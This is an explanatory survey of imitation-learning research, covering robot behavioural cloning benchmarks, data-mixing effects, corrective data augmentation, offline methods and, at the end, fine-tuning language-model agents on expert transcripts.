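In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020), Toyer, Shah and colleagues created eight tasks in which a small simulated robot drives around a flat workspace and pushes coloured blocks. Each policy learned from ten demonstrations. All the demonstrations of a task start from the same layout, but the tests change the blocks' colours, shapes, positions or number, or the friction and motor strength.

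In the FixColour task, the workspace contains several coloured regions with one block in each. One block has a different colour from its region, and the robot has to push it out without disturbing the others. Because the layout never changes, the mismatched block is always in the same place. The robot is meant to learn to push out the block that doesn't match, but it can also reproduce the demonstrations by pushing out whatever block is in that region or by driving along the same curve every time.

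Toyer and colleagues chose the layouts so that a person watching the demonstrations could work out the intended rule. The trained policies tended to drive a similar forward arc wherever they started, so they had learned a movement rather than the rule about colours. More demonstrations from the same layout would not correct this, because all the candidate rules lead to the same actions in that layout.

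Even a person couldn't resolve some ambiguities in the demonstrations. In MoveToCorner, the robot pushes a block from the bottom right corner to the top left. If the block started somewhere else, the goal could be the top left corner or the side opposite the block. Toyer and colleagues left out the random-position test for this task because the demonstrations don't show which goal is intended.

### Scores by type of change

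The table compares behavioural cloning with Ho and Ermon's adversarial method. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the last two columns are averages over all the tasks a test applies to.

| What the test changes | FixColour, cloning | FixColour, adversarial | All tasks, cloning | All tasks, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Positions, by up to 5% | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
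| Positions, completely | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Colours | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Shapes | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The adversarial policy solved FixColour almost perfectly in the original layout but usually failed when the positions or colours changed. Even its score of 0.25 on new colours may overstate its ability, since a policy that always clears the same region succeeds whenever the mismatch happens to be there. New shapes and changes in friction and motor strength made little difference. When the number of blocks changed along with their shapes, colours and positions, both methods scored below 0.2 on FixColour.

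The demonstrators had deliberately used several strategies for each task. When sorting blocks by colour, for example, they built the groups in different places and in different orders. This made the recorded movements more varied, but none of the recordings showed what to do from a different starting layout.

Toyer and colleagues also tried *image augmentation*, which randomly alters the training images. They shifted the images by up to 5%, rotated them by up to 5 degrees, varied the colours slightly and added noise. Pomerleau had also shifted road images, but he corrected the steering command to match, whereas Toyer and colleagues left the action unchanged. For cloning, augmentation raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.56 when positions changed slightly, but only from 0.12 to 0.14 when they changed completely. Nearly all the benefit came from the shifts and rotations. The colour changes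 were too small to give the policy an example of a red block turning blue.

The camera view affected which changes a policy could handle. In MoveToRegion, the robot has to drive into a coloured region. With a view centred on the robot, policies tended to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forward, which also works for a region in a new position. When the region moved, cloning scored 0.48 with this view and 0.09 with a fixed view of the whole workspace. But when the region's colour changed, the adversarial method did much better with the fixed view, scoring 0.95 against 0.40 with the robot-centred view.

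These were small networks trained on very few demonstrations, but much larger policies can have a similar problem, as π0.5 did when an instruction named a different object in a familiar scene.

### A low average error on the wrong mixture

A dataset can mislead even if it contains every state the expert visits. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) show this in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, using an example adapted from Ross and Bagnell. The task has three states: the start, on course and off course. The expert goes from the start to the on-course state and stays there. The learner acts correctly once it is on course, but sometimes takes the wrong first action and then stays off course for the rest of the run.

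Suppose a run has 100 steps, each wrong action has a cost of 1, and the learner gets the first action wrong 10% of the time. If a wrong first action makes every later action wrong too, the learner's expected extra cost is $0.1 \times 100 = 10$. The start makes up 1% of the steps in complete expert runs, so the average error over those steps is $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. The quadratic bound $T^2\epsilon$ is then $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$, which equals the expected extra cost.

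Now suppose the start makes up only one in 10,000 recorded steps. The policy is the same, but the measured error falls to 0.00001 and the formula gives 0.1, a hundredth of the true cost. In general, if the start makes up a share $\delta$ of the data and the first action is wrong with probability $q$, the formula gives $T^2\delta q$, while the true cost is $Tq$. The formula is therefore too low whenever $\delta$ is below $1/T$, and it approaches zero as the start becomes rarer. In the extreme case, an operator records sub-tasks separately and the boundary between them never appears in the data, so its share is zero.

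The proportions matter when the network can't fit every state, because training then gives up accuracy on rare states to gain it on common ones. They would not matter if the policy made no errors in any state.

### Reweighting without a simulator

ALICE corrects the proportions by running the policy in a simulator. Seo and colleagues' method, DrilDICE, needs only the recorded steps. It looks for a mix of states $d$ in which the policy would do badly, and trains the policy on that mix:

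$$\min_{\pi}\max_{d}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\left[C_\pi(s)\right] - \alpha\, D_f(d \,\|\, d_D).$$

$C_\pi(s)$ is the policy's loss in state $s$, $d_D$ is the mix in the recordings, and $D_f$ measures how far apart the two mixes are. A larger $\alpha$ keeps $d$ closer to the recordings. Without further limits, the worst mix could consist of a single state, which no run would produce. DrilDICE therefore requires

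$$d(s') = (1-\gamma)\,\rho_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s' \mid s,a)\,d(s,a),$$

where $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $P$ gives the probability of each next state, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the condition assigns 1% of the time to the beginning of a run and the other 99% to wherever the preceding steps lead.

In the three-state example, no action leads back to the start, so the start's share must be exactly 1%. If the start makes up one in 10,000 recorded steps, its loss has to count 100 times as much, and the weighted average error is 0.001 again.

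In practice, a second network $\nu$ estimates the error still to come from each state. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, DrilDICE computes $e = C_\pi(s) + \gamma\nu(s') - \nu(s)$. In one version of the method, the step's weight is $\max(0,\,1 + e/\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a step with $e = 0.5$ gets a weight of 2 and a step with $e = -0.5$ gets a weight of 0. A step can therefore get a high weight because the policy errs there or because it leads to states where the policy errs.

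### What reweighting achieved

Seo and colleagues first tested DrilDICE on a grid of four rooms, where the policy has to reach a goal. They resampled the expert's data so that one room made up 40% of it. When they raised the third room's share from 8.9% to 40%, a cloned policy chose the expert's action in 26 of that room's 27 states but made more mistakes elsewhere. On a scale where the expert scores 100, cloning averaged 88.5 and DrilDICE 95.0. In the worst quarter of runs, cloning scored 55.3 and DrilDICE 80.2.

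Most of this improvement may come from the condition on $d$ rather than from the search for a bad mix. A comparison method that has the same condition but favours states where the policy does well averaged 94.2. Seo and colleagues also added one example of every state to the data, so that every state had data to reweight.

The comparison method did badly on three simulated bodies that walk, hop or run, usually worse than plain cloning. In one group of tests, Seo and colleagues changed the proportions of different states and actions. DrilDICE had the highest average in 17 of 18 settings according to their results table, although they report 14 of 15 in the text. In another group of tests, they varied which part of the expert's runs supplied most of the recorded steps.

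| Part of the run recorded most | Walker2d, cloning | Walker2d, DrilDICE | HalfCheetah, cloning | HalfCheetah, DrilDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parts equally | 29.0 | 81.2 | 33.7 | 44.2 |
| Beginning | 61.5 | 84.3 | 72.7 | 77.1 |
| Middle | 6.7 | 52.6 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| End | 8.1 | 48.2 | 2.4 | 5.7 |

Both methods did best when the data came mostly from early steps, probably because a body that never starts moving can't reach the later states. Reweighting helped the walker a great deal, but HalfCheetah still did poorly when the recordings contained few early steps. Each figure is an average of only five training runs, but the differences for the walker are far larger than the variation between runs. All the actions come from a consistent expert, so the results don't show what reweighting would do with recordings from several people.

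### Demonstrators of unequal skill

The robomimic datasets, which accompany *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, come from six operators who each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. The researchers labelled two operators "better", two "okay" and two "worse", according to how experienced they were. In the Square task, a simulated arm picks up a square nut and places it on a rod. The table shows the success rates of cloned policies with and without a memory of recent observations.

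| Operators | Demonstrations | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Better | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse and better | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| All six | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |

Adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better ones lowered the success rate of policies without memory and raised it for policies with memory. This is possibly because a policy with memory can identify the style it is following from the last few movements, while a policy without memory has to choose a style again at every step. Each figure averages three training runs, so the differences are approximate. The mixed sets are also larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of mixing from that of having more data.

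Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, separated these effects by training policies with memory on demonstration sets of many sizes. They asked how many demonstrations one group of operators would need to match another group's success rate. On Square, with robomimic's 25-second limit per run, the worse operators needed 1.55 times as many as the better ones. With a 100-second limit, they needed 1.11 times as many.

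These operators were therefore "worse" in large part because they were slow, and the policies copied their pace. With 100 demonstrations, the policies trained on the worse operators succeeded in 35% of runs within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds. Those trained on the better operators improved only from 55% to 57%. On Can, where the arm moves a can between bins, the longer limit reduced the factor only from 1.88 to 1.61, so slowness explains less of the difference there.

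### The cost of mixing operators

If each demonstration kept its separate value in a mixed set, a set with a share $p$ from the worse operators would need $k$ times as many demonstrations as a set from the better ones, where

$$\frac{1}{k} = (1-p) + \frac{p}{1.55}.$$

For an equal mixture, $k$ is about 1.22, so it would take 49 mixed demonstrations to match 40 from the better operators. Guo and colleagues found that a mixed set needs 13% more than this, or about 55. The 13% estimate has a 95% interval of 6% to 21% and hardly changed with longer time limits. On Can, the mixed set needed 9% more.

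The worse operators' demonstrations are almost twice as long, so they supply about two thirds of the training examples in an equal mixture. When Guo and colleagues retrained the policies with equal weight for each demonstration, performance still dropped by 14%, so this imbalance probably doesn't explain the extra drop. Conflicting styles are a more likely cause. With 40 demonstrations, even mixing those of the two better operators did worse than using one operator's alone, by an amount comparable to a drop from 44% to 30% success.

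With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds per run, policies trained on an equal mixture of demonstrations from better and worse operators succeeded in 47% of runs, compared with 52% for policies trained only on the worse operators' demonstrations. These results come from four operators and two simulated tasks, and a smaller test with Diffusion Policy was inconclusive about the harm from mixing.

Adding demonstrations from worse operators can still be worthwhile. On Square with the 25-second limit, adding 40 of them to 40 from better operators helped as much as about 18 more from the better operators would have. But the worse operators' demonstrations take longer to record. Guo and colleagues calculate that, if recording time is the only cost, these 40 are cheaper than the 18 only if the worse operators earn less than about a quarter of the better operators' hourly pay.

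### When variety helps

*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) identifies two properties that affect how far a learner's states drift from the expert's. *Action divergence* is the difference between the learner's and the expert's actions in the same state. *Transition diversity* is the variety of states that can follow the same action in the same state. When people handle the same situation differently, their actions are harder to copy, which can increase action divergence. But variation in what happens to the objects can show the learner more states, with an expert's response to each.

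Diversity in the demonstrations therefore helps most when it adds situations the learner will meet and the demonstrators respond to them consistently. DART's noisy demonstrations and Pomerleau's shifted road images both provide this kind of diversity, which MAGICAL's single starting layout lacks. Different solutions to the same situation are harder to learn from, because a policy that averages them may follow none of them.

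A policy that can represent several distinct actions may learn more than one solution. Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, provide a way to measure this. In one of their tasks, a robot arm has to get past six obstacles, and they recorded four demonstrations of each of 24 possible routes. If a trained policy takes route $\beta$ with probability $\pi(\beta)$, its diversity is

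$$H = -\sum_{\beta}\pi(\beta)\log_{24}\pi(\beta).$$

A policy that always takes the same route scores 0, one that uses 12 routes equally scores 0.78, and one that uses all 24 equally scores 1. When the starting layout varies, a policy could score well even if it always took the same route from any given layout, so Jia and colleagues also calculate diversity for each layout separately.

The operator's skill may matter less if a program supplies the variety. *MimicGen* (2023) describes a system that generates large datasets from a few human demonstrations. Policies trained on data generated from ten demonstrations by a better, an okay or a worse robomimic operator succeeded in 90.7%, 90.0% and 90.7% of runs, respectively, on the basic version of Square. On a harder version, they succeeded in 73.3%, 64.0% and 59.3%, so the choice of operator still made a difference. Each dataset also came from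 one person's demonstrations, which avoids conflicts between operators.

### How people stray from the task

Researchers often simulate imperfect demonstrators by adding random noise to an expert's actions. *Demonstration Sidetracks* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead studied real demonstrations by 40 passers-by in a university building. Each person used a game controller to steer a robot arm and tried to pick up a jar of toppings and pour some over ice cream. They had up to three minutes to practise and one attempt, and 33 succeeded.

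Fang and colleagues replayed the recordings and marked four kinds of *sidetrack*: trying out the controls, mistakes, pauses of at least a second, and back-and-forth movements to line up the gripper. People made about 14 sidetracks each, which took up 48% of the recorded time. When people were moving the arm, they moved it along or around only one axis 75% of the time, probably because each button or stick controlled one kind of movement.

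The sidetracks looked systematic. Of the movements to line up the gripper, 73% started and ended within 10 cm of a jar or the ice cream cup. Fang and colleagues also report that sidetracks cluster around changes from one sub-task to the next, but the evidence for this is weaker. For example, 59% of mistakes came within four seconds of a change. The task has six changes and took 84 seconds on average, so if the four seconds count on both sides, these periods could cover up to 48 seconds, or 57% of the run. Mistakes spread evenly over the run could therefore produce nearly the same figure.

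If sidetracks do cluster there, a complete recording may be least consistent at the boundaries missing from separate recordings. Fang and colleagues didn't train a policy on the data, so the effect on a learner is unknown. Pauses can leave a robot stuck, as in *VREgo*, but cutting out every sidetrack could also remove useful examples of correction, such as a person lining up a crooked gripper.

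## Picking up objects with chopsticks: adding data without the expert

DAgger and DART need the expert to be present during data collection, which is demanding when the task is delicate. In *Grasping with Chopsticks*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2020) taught a robot arm to pick up small objects with chopsticks. When they added noise during the demonstrations, as DART does, the expert's success rate fell by 18%, and they estimated that collecting the data took 43% longer. They therefore wrote a program that makes corrective examples from finished demonstrations.

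The objects were a cube with 1 cm sides and two balls, 2 cm and 1.4 cm across. For each object, one person recorded 500 successful grasps by remote control, each lasting about six seconds. The state contains the position, rotation and opening of the chopsticks and the position of the object. The action is the chopsticks' next target pose. The arm's parts flex slightly, so the tips could be 1 to 6 mm from their calculated position, an error that can approach the smaller ball's 7 mm radius.

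### Noisy copies of recorded states

In each batch of training examples, the program picks 20% of the state-action pairs, adds a little random noise to the state and leaves the action as it was:

$$(s,\,a)\;\rightarrow\;(s+\varepsilon,\,a), \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma).$$

Suppose the tips are 50 mm above the table in the recording and the command is to go to 48 mm. A noisy copy might put the tips 3 mm further left but keep the same command, so the policy learns to return to the recorded path as it descends. The program can generate enough of these copies to cover the likely deviations without more demonstrations from the expert, so Ke and colleagues don't fit the noise to the learner's errors as DART does.

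They also measured all positions from the object instead of from the robot, so that grasps from all over the table overlap near the object. Finally, they added a fallback for states far from all the recorded ones. In those states, a simpler program finds the most similar recorded states and combines their actions, which keeps the commanded pose within the range of the recordings. The table shows success rates from 25 attempts per object.

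| Version | Cube | 2 cm ball | 1.4 cm ball | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, positions measured from the robot | 84% | 16% | 12% | 37.3% |
| Cloning, positions measured from the object | 92% | 16% | 24% | 44.0% |
| + noisy copies | 92% | 76% | 48% | 72.0% |
| + fallback for unfamiliar states | 96% | 84% | 60% | 80.0% |
| Human expert | 100% | 80% | 68% | 82.7% |

The noisy copies account for 28 of the 42.7 points gained. On the larger ball, they raised successes from 4 to 19 out of 25, far more than chance would explain. The fallback added only six successes in 75 attempts, so its contribution is less certain. With the noisy copies alone, the robot still had trouble with objects at the far side of the table and sometimes just rotated the chopsticks when it got there. The final version occasionally missed a grasp by less than a millimetre.

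### When the copied action is a correction

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CCIL*, define what makes such an example valid. Let $f(s,a)$ be the change in the state when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The action is a correction for a displaced state $\tilde s$ if it leads to within a small distance $\epsilon_c$ of some recorded state $s^*$:

$$\lVert \tilde s + f(\tilde s, a) - s^* \rVert \le \epsilon_c.$$

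The chopsticks meet this condition in free space because the action is a target pose. If the arm reached its target within one step, $f(s,a)$ would equal $a - s$, and $\tilde s + f(\tilde s,a)$ would equal $a$ for any displacement. If the arm covers only half the distance in each step, an error of 3 mm shrinks to 1.5 mm and then to 0.75 mm. But if the recorded action were a movement, such as "2 mm down", tips that started 3 mm too far left would descend and stay 3 mm too far left. The 2020 paper gives torque control as another case where the condition fails, since a command to turn a joint with a certain force doesn't specify where the arm should end up.

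Close to contact, the copied action can be wrong even with target poses. Suppose the tips are on either side of the 1.4 cm ball, level with its centre, and the recorded command is to close. A noisy copy moves the tips 5 mm towards the robot but keeps that command. The ball is only about 10 mm wide there and its sides slope away, so if the chopsticks close before the arm has moved back, they pinch the ball off-centre and it shoots out. The right action is to stay open until the arm has moved back, then close. With the tips 10 cm above the table, the same displacement would be harmless.

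CCIL handles contact by leaving it out. It trains a network $\hat f$ on the demonstrations to predict how the state changes, then searches for nearby states from which a recorded action would lead to a recorded state. The network's error at such a state is at most

$$\epsilon + (K_1 + K_2)\,\lVert \tilde s - s^* \rVert,$$

where $\epsilon$ is its error at the recorded state, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ limit how quickly the true dynamics and the network's predictions change from one state to the next. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 mm and $K_1 + K_2$ is 0.2, the error 2 mm away is at most 0.5 mm. At the moment of contact, a tiny displacement can decide whether the ball comes along with the chopsticks, so $K_1$ has no useful limit. CCIL discards such regions when it generates examples. This avoids harmful ones, but it also means that the grasp itself, where precision matters most, gets no extra data.

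### Moving the object

Noise of a few millimetres can't show the robot an object on the other side of the table. The system in *MimicGen* does this in simulation by moving whole pieces of a demonstration:

1. It cuts each human demonstration into segments, one for each object that the robot handles in turn.
2. It places the objects at random and chooses a recorded segment for the first one.
3. It moves and rotates the segment together with its object.
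4. The arm travels in a straight line to the start of the segment and follows it, opening and closing the gripper as the person did.
5. It does the same for the remaining segments and keeps the run only if the task succeeds.

If matrices describe position and rotation, with $X_O$ and $X_{O'}$ for the object in the old and new scenes and $X_t$ for the gripper's recorded target, the new target is

$$X'_t = X_{O'}\,X_O^{-1}\,X_t.$$

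If a mug is 10 cm further right and faces the opposite way, the gripper's path moves 10 cm to the right and turns by 180 degrees around the mug. The method assumes that each segment depends on a single object, that someone has specified the order of the segments, and that the system can find each object's exact position while it generates data. The trained policy needs only camera images and the robot's own readings.

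The researchers generated 1,000 demonstrations for each version of a task, in most cases from ten human ones. On the basic version of Square, policies succeeded in 90.7% of runs when trained on generated data, but only 11.3% when trained on the ten originals alone. Training on 200 generated demonstrations worked about as well as training on 200 human ones. Policies did worse when they had to assemble parts precisely from widely varying layouts. In a task with three parts to fit together, generated data raised success from 1.3% to 82.0% on the original layouts, but success reached only 13.3% on the most varied ones, even though all 1,000 demonstrations used for training on those layouts had succeeded.

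Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Static In, Dynamic Out*, use imagined changes to prepare a robot for objects that move while it reaches for them, such as parts on a conveyor belt. People demonstrate the task only with stationary objects. The policy receives camera images and the object's position, and predicts chunks of 16 actions, of which the arm executes eight. During training, the method, SIDO, imagines that the object will have moved by $\delta$ in a random horizontal direction by the end of the chunk. It changes the position input accordingly, leaves the images alone and shifts the recorded target positions:

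$$\tilde a_{t+k} = a_{t+k} + \rho_k\,\delta, \qquad \rho_k = \min(k/7,\,1), \qquad k = 0,\ldots,15.$$

With a displacement of 14 mm, the first target does not move, the fourth moves by 6 mm, and the eighth and all later ones move by the full 14 mm. One example in five remains unchanged so that the policy can still handle stationary objects. When the robot runs, a separate program predicts where the object will be at the end of the chunk and supplies that position.

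SIDO assumes that the gripper should meet a moving object in the same relative position as a stationary one and that nothing blocks the shifted path. In a simulated stacking task with an object sliding back and forth at 2 cm per second, a Diffusion Policy that received the object's current position succeeded in 3 of 20 runs, while one trained with SIDO succeeded in 18. None of the comparison policies received the predicted position, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new training data from that of the prediction. On a real arm that picked a capsule off a moving stage, successes rose from 7 to 11 out of 20, a difference that could be due to chance.

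SIDO lowered success for one combination of task and policy. With a policy designed to recognise rotated versions of a scene, success at grasping a mug that slid back and forth fell from 35% to 10%. Shin and colleagues attribute this to small differences between the commanded and actual paths, which were enough to miss a precise grasp. Success also fell at higher speeds. In the stacking task, the simple version shown above succeeded 90% of the time at 2 cm per second but 5% at 6 cm per second. A version that adjusts the actions with a learned model of how the arm responds to commands still succeeded 25% of the time.

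Recording people as they pick up moving objects is a poor alternative, at least in small numbers. People succeeded in 59.8% of attempts when the object moved and 98.5% when it stood still. A policy trained on 64 recordings with moving objects succeeded in 1 of 20 runs with random motion, while SIDO succeeded in 5 of 20 using 64 recordings of stationary objects. Both success rates are low, and the difference may be due to chance. Shin and colleagues point out that each real recording contains only one path of the object, while SIDO samples every horizontal direction.

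### Practising in a model learned from poorer data

Instead of inventing new states, Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, add a large batch of data from a policy that does the task badly. The batch contains transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state. The learner also has a small number of state-action pairs from an expert. The algorithm, MILO, has three steps:

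1. It trains several networks on the batch to predict the next state.
2. It computes a penalty $b(s,a)$ from the largest disagreement between any two of these networks, which tends to be high where the batch has few examples.
3. It lets the policy practise inside the learned model by adversarial imitation and adds the penalty to the cost.

The third step solves

$$\min_\pi \max_f\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi,\,\text{model}}\left[f(s,a)+b(s,a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{expert}}\left[f(s,a)\right],$$

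where $f$ does the work of the classifier by assigning a high cost to whatever the learner does more often than the expert. In practice, MILO also adds the usual cloning loss on the expert's pairs.

MILO depends on *partial coverage*, which means that

$$C = \max_{s,a}\;\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_B(s,a)}$$

must be finite, where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_B$ are the shares of a state-action pair in the expert's runs and in the batch. Spencer and colleagues' ratio requires the expert to have visited the learner's states, whereas this one requires the batch to include what the expert does. If the batch lacks a grasp that the expert makes, $C$ is infinite. The batch can leave out whatever the expert doesn't do, because the penalty keeps the policy away from it.

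With high probability, the extra cost over $T$ steps is at most

$$8T^2\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_E}\left[\min(\sigma(s,a),1)\right] + 2T\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\sigma$ bounds the model's error, $n$ is the number of expert pairs, $\mathcal F$ is the set of functions that $f$ may come from and $\delta$ sets the confidence level. The factor $T^2$ now multiplies the model's error along the expert's path, which more of the cheap data can reduce. Park and Yang (2022), in *Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data*, find a similar exchange for a closely related method. If they discount future rewards by 1% per step, their bound multiplies the error from having few expert pairs by 200, and the model's error by 20,000 times a coverage ratio. They conclude that the coverage of the poorer data matters more than the number of expert demonstrations.

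Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five simulated bodies, with a million steps of poorer data for each. They deliberately used very few expert pairs, because plain cloning can imitate these experts from a single complete run. MILO came close to the expert on three of the five bodies, but using so few expert pairs favours it in the comparison with cloning.

Chang and colleagues also replaced the batch with data from worse policies. On HalfCheetah, MILO earned 96% of the expert's reward with the original batch and 1% when the policy that supplied the batch was about half as good. On Ant, a four-legged body, the same change lowered the result only from 102% to 99%, but a batch of random actions lowered it to 21%. They use the reward of the policy that supplied the batch as a stand-in for coverage. A policy can earn little reward and still make most of the right movements, which may be why the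 first change hardly affected Ant. All these tests used exact states, and they leave control from camera images to future work.

### Learning from play and failed attempts

*Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) adds play data to the expert demonstrations, along with recordings that people usually throw away, such as failed attempts and demonstrations of half a task. Its method, RISE, uses *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns rewarding behaviour from a fixed set of recordings without further practice. RISE gives every step of an expert demonstration a reward of 1 and every other step a reward of 0. A movement from the play data is still valuable if it leads to a state from which an expert demonstration continues.

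Suppose that rewards count 1% less for each step into the future and that the task never ends. A state in the expert's recordings is then worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. If one recorded movement reaches such a state after 10 steps and another after 50, the movements are worth about $0.99^{10}\times 100 \approx 90$ and $0.99^{50}\times 100 \approx 61$, so the robot should choose the first. To act on these values, RISE trains a Diffusion Policy on all the data, samples 64 action chunks from it, and uses the one with the highest estimated value.

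Two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state. Huang and colleagues found that the estimated values were still reasonable between nearby states, but that the proposals were too narrow and often left out the best action. RISE widens them by limiting how sharply the policy's output can change between neighbouring states, and by copying actions from one recording to another when a pretrained vision network represents two states similarly. The copying resembles the chopstick method, but uses a similar state from another recording instead of random noise. It has the same weakness in places that need precision, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to know where those places are.

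The table shows success rates on four simulated tasks, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Added data | Cloning the expert data only | Cloning all the data | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a square nut on a peg | Play | 18.7% | 0% | 50.7% |
| Pick up a T-shaped block that lies on its side, then insert it | Play and tipping | 0% | 0% | 51.3% |
| Thread a needle-like object through a small hole | Play | 17.3% | 0% | 22.7% |
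| Open a drawer and put a mug in it | Half-finished and failed attempts | 31.3% | 32.7% | 40.7% |

In the first three tasks, the objects started from a wider area than in the expert's recordings. Cloning all the data failed there because the policy imitated the play as readily as the task. The play recordings that helped with the peg also helped with hanging the nut on a hook, where success rose from 18.0% to 47.9%. Play that only brings an object back to familiar states is easier to reuse than the play-based recordings that Ablett and colleagues made for each main task.

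The T-shaped block always stood upright in the expert's recordings. The added data included 104 recordings of someone tipping it upright, and RISE combined that movement with the expert's insertion. The method RISE builds on, which lacks the widening steps, succeeded in 8.0% of runs.

The mug task is closest to recording sub-tasks separately. In some of the added recordings, a person opened the drawer but failed to grasp the mug. In others, the drawer was already open and the person only put the mug in. Adding these 85 recordings improved the result by about nine points, a modest gain given the variation between training runs. The data also included 20 complete expert demonstrations, so the test doesn't show whether the separate sub-tasks would have been enough without a recording of the transition between them.

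RISE helped little with threading, which needs great precision. On a real robot folding cloth, RISE succeeded in 24% of runs and cloning the expert data succeeded in 0%. Huang and colleagues also found cases where the expert data and the added data did not overlap even after widening, so the robot had no route from one to the other.

### Filling a gap at a grasp or release

Suppose no expert recording shows the robot letting go of a block it has just placed. The table compares what each method could do about this gap and about a missing movement between two sub-tasks. The entries are inferences from how the methods work, and the experiments test only some of them.

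| Method | Movement between sub-tasks | Grasp or release |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies of states | Only close to the recorded ends | No |
| MimicGen | Yes, through free space | No |
| SIDO | No | No |
| MILO | If the poorer data contain it | If the poorer data contain it and the expert data show the result |
| RISE | If the added recordings contain it | If the added recordings contain it and the expert data continue afterwards |

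The first three methods take their gripper commands from the demonstrations. They can place a recorded grasp somewhere new, but they can't produce one that nobody recorded. MimicGen can still connect two sub-tasks, because it moves the arm in a straight line to the start of each segment. This works only if the gripper is in the right state. If the recording of the second sub-task begins with an open gripper, the arm will copy that command and drop the block, and MimicGen will discard the run as a failure.

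MILO could learn about releasing blocks from a clumsy policy that drops them all over the table, since those transitions teach the model what happens when the gripper opens. Whether the policy learns to let go also depends on the expert's data. If the data include finished stacks with an empty gripper above them, the adversarial cost favours reaching that state. If they end with the block still in the gripper, the cost penalises letting go because it looks unlike the expert. In both cases, the model has to predict correctly whether the block stays on the stack, which involves the kind of contact that CCIL avoids.

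The evidence for filling a gap in the expert data is strongest for RISE, because tipping the block was a necessary step that the data lacked. But the expert's recordings continued from the upright block, so tipping it led to a reward. If a task ends with a release, there may be no expert recording after it. The reward would then not favor the release, even if the play data contained hundreds of releases. Someone would have to record the ending or write a program for it, as Larchenko did for the second block.

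## Language models trained on expert transcripts

A language model is a network that predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a text. Developers first *pretrain* it on a huge collection of general text. Many then *fine-tune* it on transcripts of an expert, either a person or a stronger model, doing the task they want it to learn. This supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning, and gaps in the transcripts matter much as gaps in the demonstrations do for a robot.

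### The state is the text so far

An *agent* is a language model that works in a series of turns and uses tools such as a command line. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define its state as the whole history,

$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the task, each $a_i$ is one turn of the agent (its reasoning and its command), and each $o_i$ is the output of that command. Within a turn, every token is a small action of its own. If the expert's turn $\tilde a_t$ has $m$ tokens, the loss is

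$$-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ln\pi(\tilde a_{t,j}\mid s_t,\,\tilde a_{t,<j}).$$

During training, the model predicts each token from the expert's text, but in use it continues text it has written itself. Language model researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces the usual remedies to scheduled sampling, an early method for text models, and to Ross and colleagues' work on imitation.

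Suppose a programmer records transcripts of bug repairs in a project she knows well. She opens the right file, edits it and runs the tests, and no command ever fails. An agent fine-tuned on these transcripts then starts on a new project and tries to open `src/dates.py`, but the file is in another folder, so the output is "No such file". Every later state of this run contains an error message, unlike any state in the fine-tuning data. The agent may look for the file, but it may also edit code it has never read, or send the same command again. If the repeated command fails too, the history contains two identical commands, and a model that has learned to continue patterns may well add a third.

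Such loops are common. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested an agent with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on 2,000 expert transcripts. It failed to submit any solution in 21.3% of its runs, and another language model classified 58% of these failures as caused by loops.

They also measured how far agents drift from the expert they imitate. They converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers and compared the agent's histories with the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, then rose sharply until turn 30 and more slowly after that, while samples of the expert's own runs stayed close to each other. The measure also counts harmless differences in approach, so it doesn't show how many failures the drift caused.

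### What the expert knew

Leo Gao's essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* suggests why the agent guessed the path in the first place. The programmer knew where the file was, so she never looked it up, and the transcripts contain no example of looking. Let $o$ be what the model can read and $u$ what only the expert knows. A perfect clone chooses actions with probability

$$P(a\mid o) = \sum_u P(u\mid o)\,P(a\mid o,u).$$

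Sampling from this sum is equivalent to guessing $u$ and then acting as confidently as someone who had seen it. If such files are in `src` in 70% of projects and in `lib` in the rest, the clone opens `src` 70% of the time and `lib` 30% of the time. It opens the wrong directory in $0.7\times 0.3 + 0.3\times 0.7 = 42\%$ of projects, and it never checks first. In the same way, a model trained on biographies by well-informed authors learns to state a birth date whether or not it has any basis for one.

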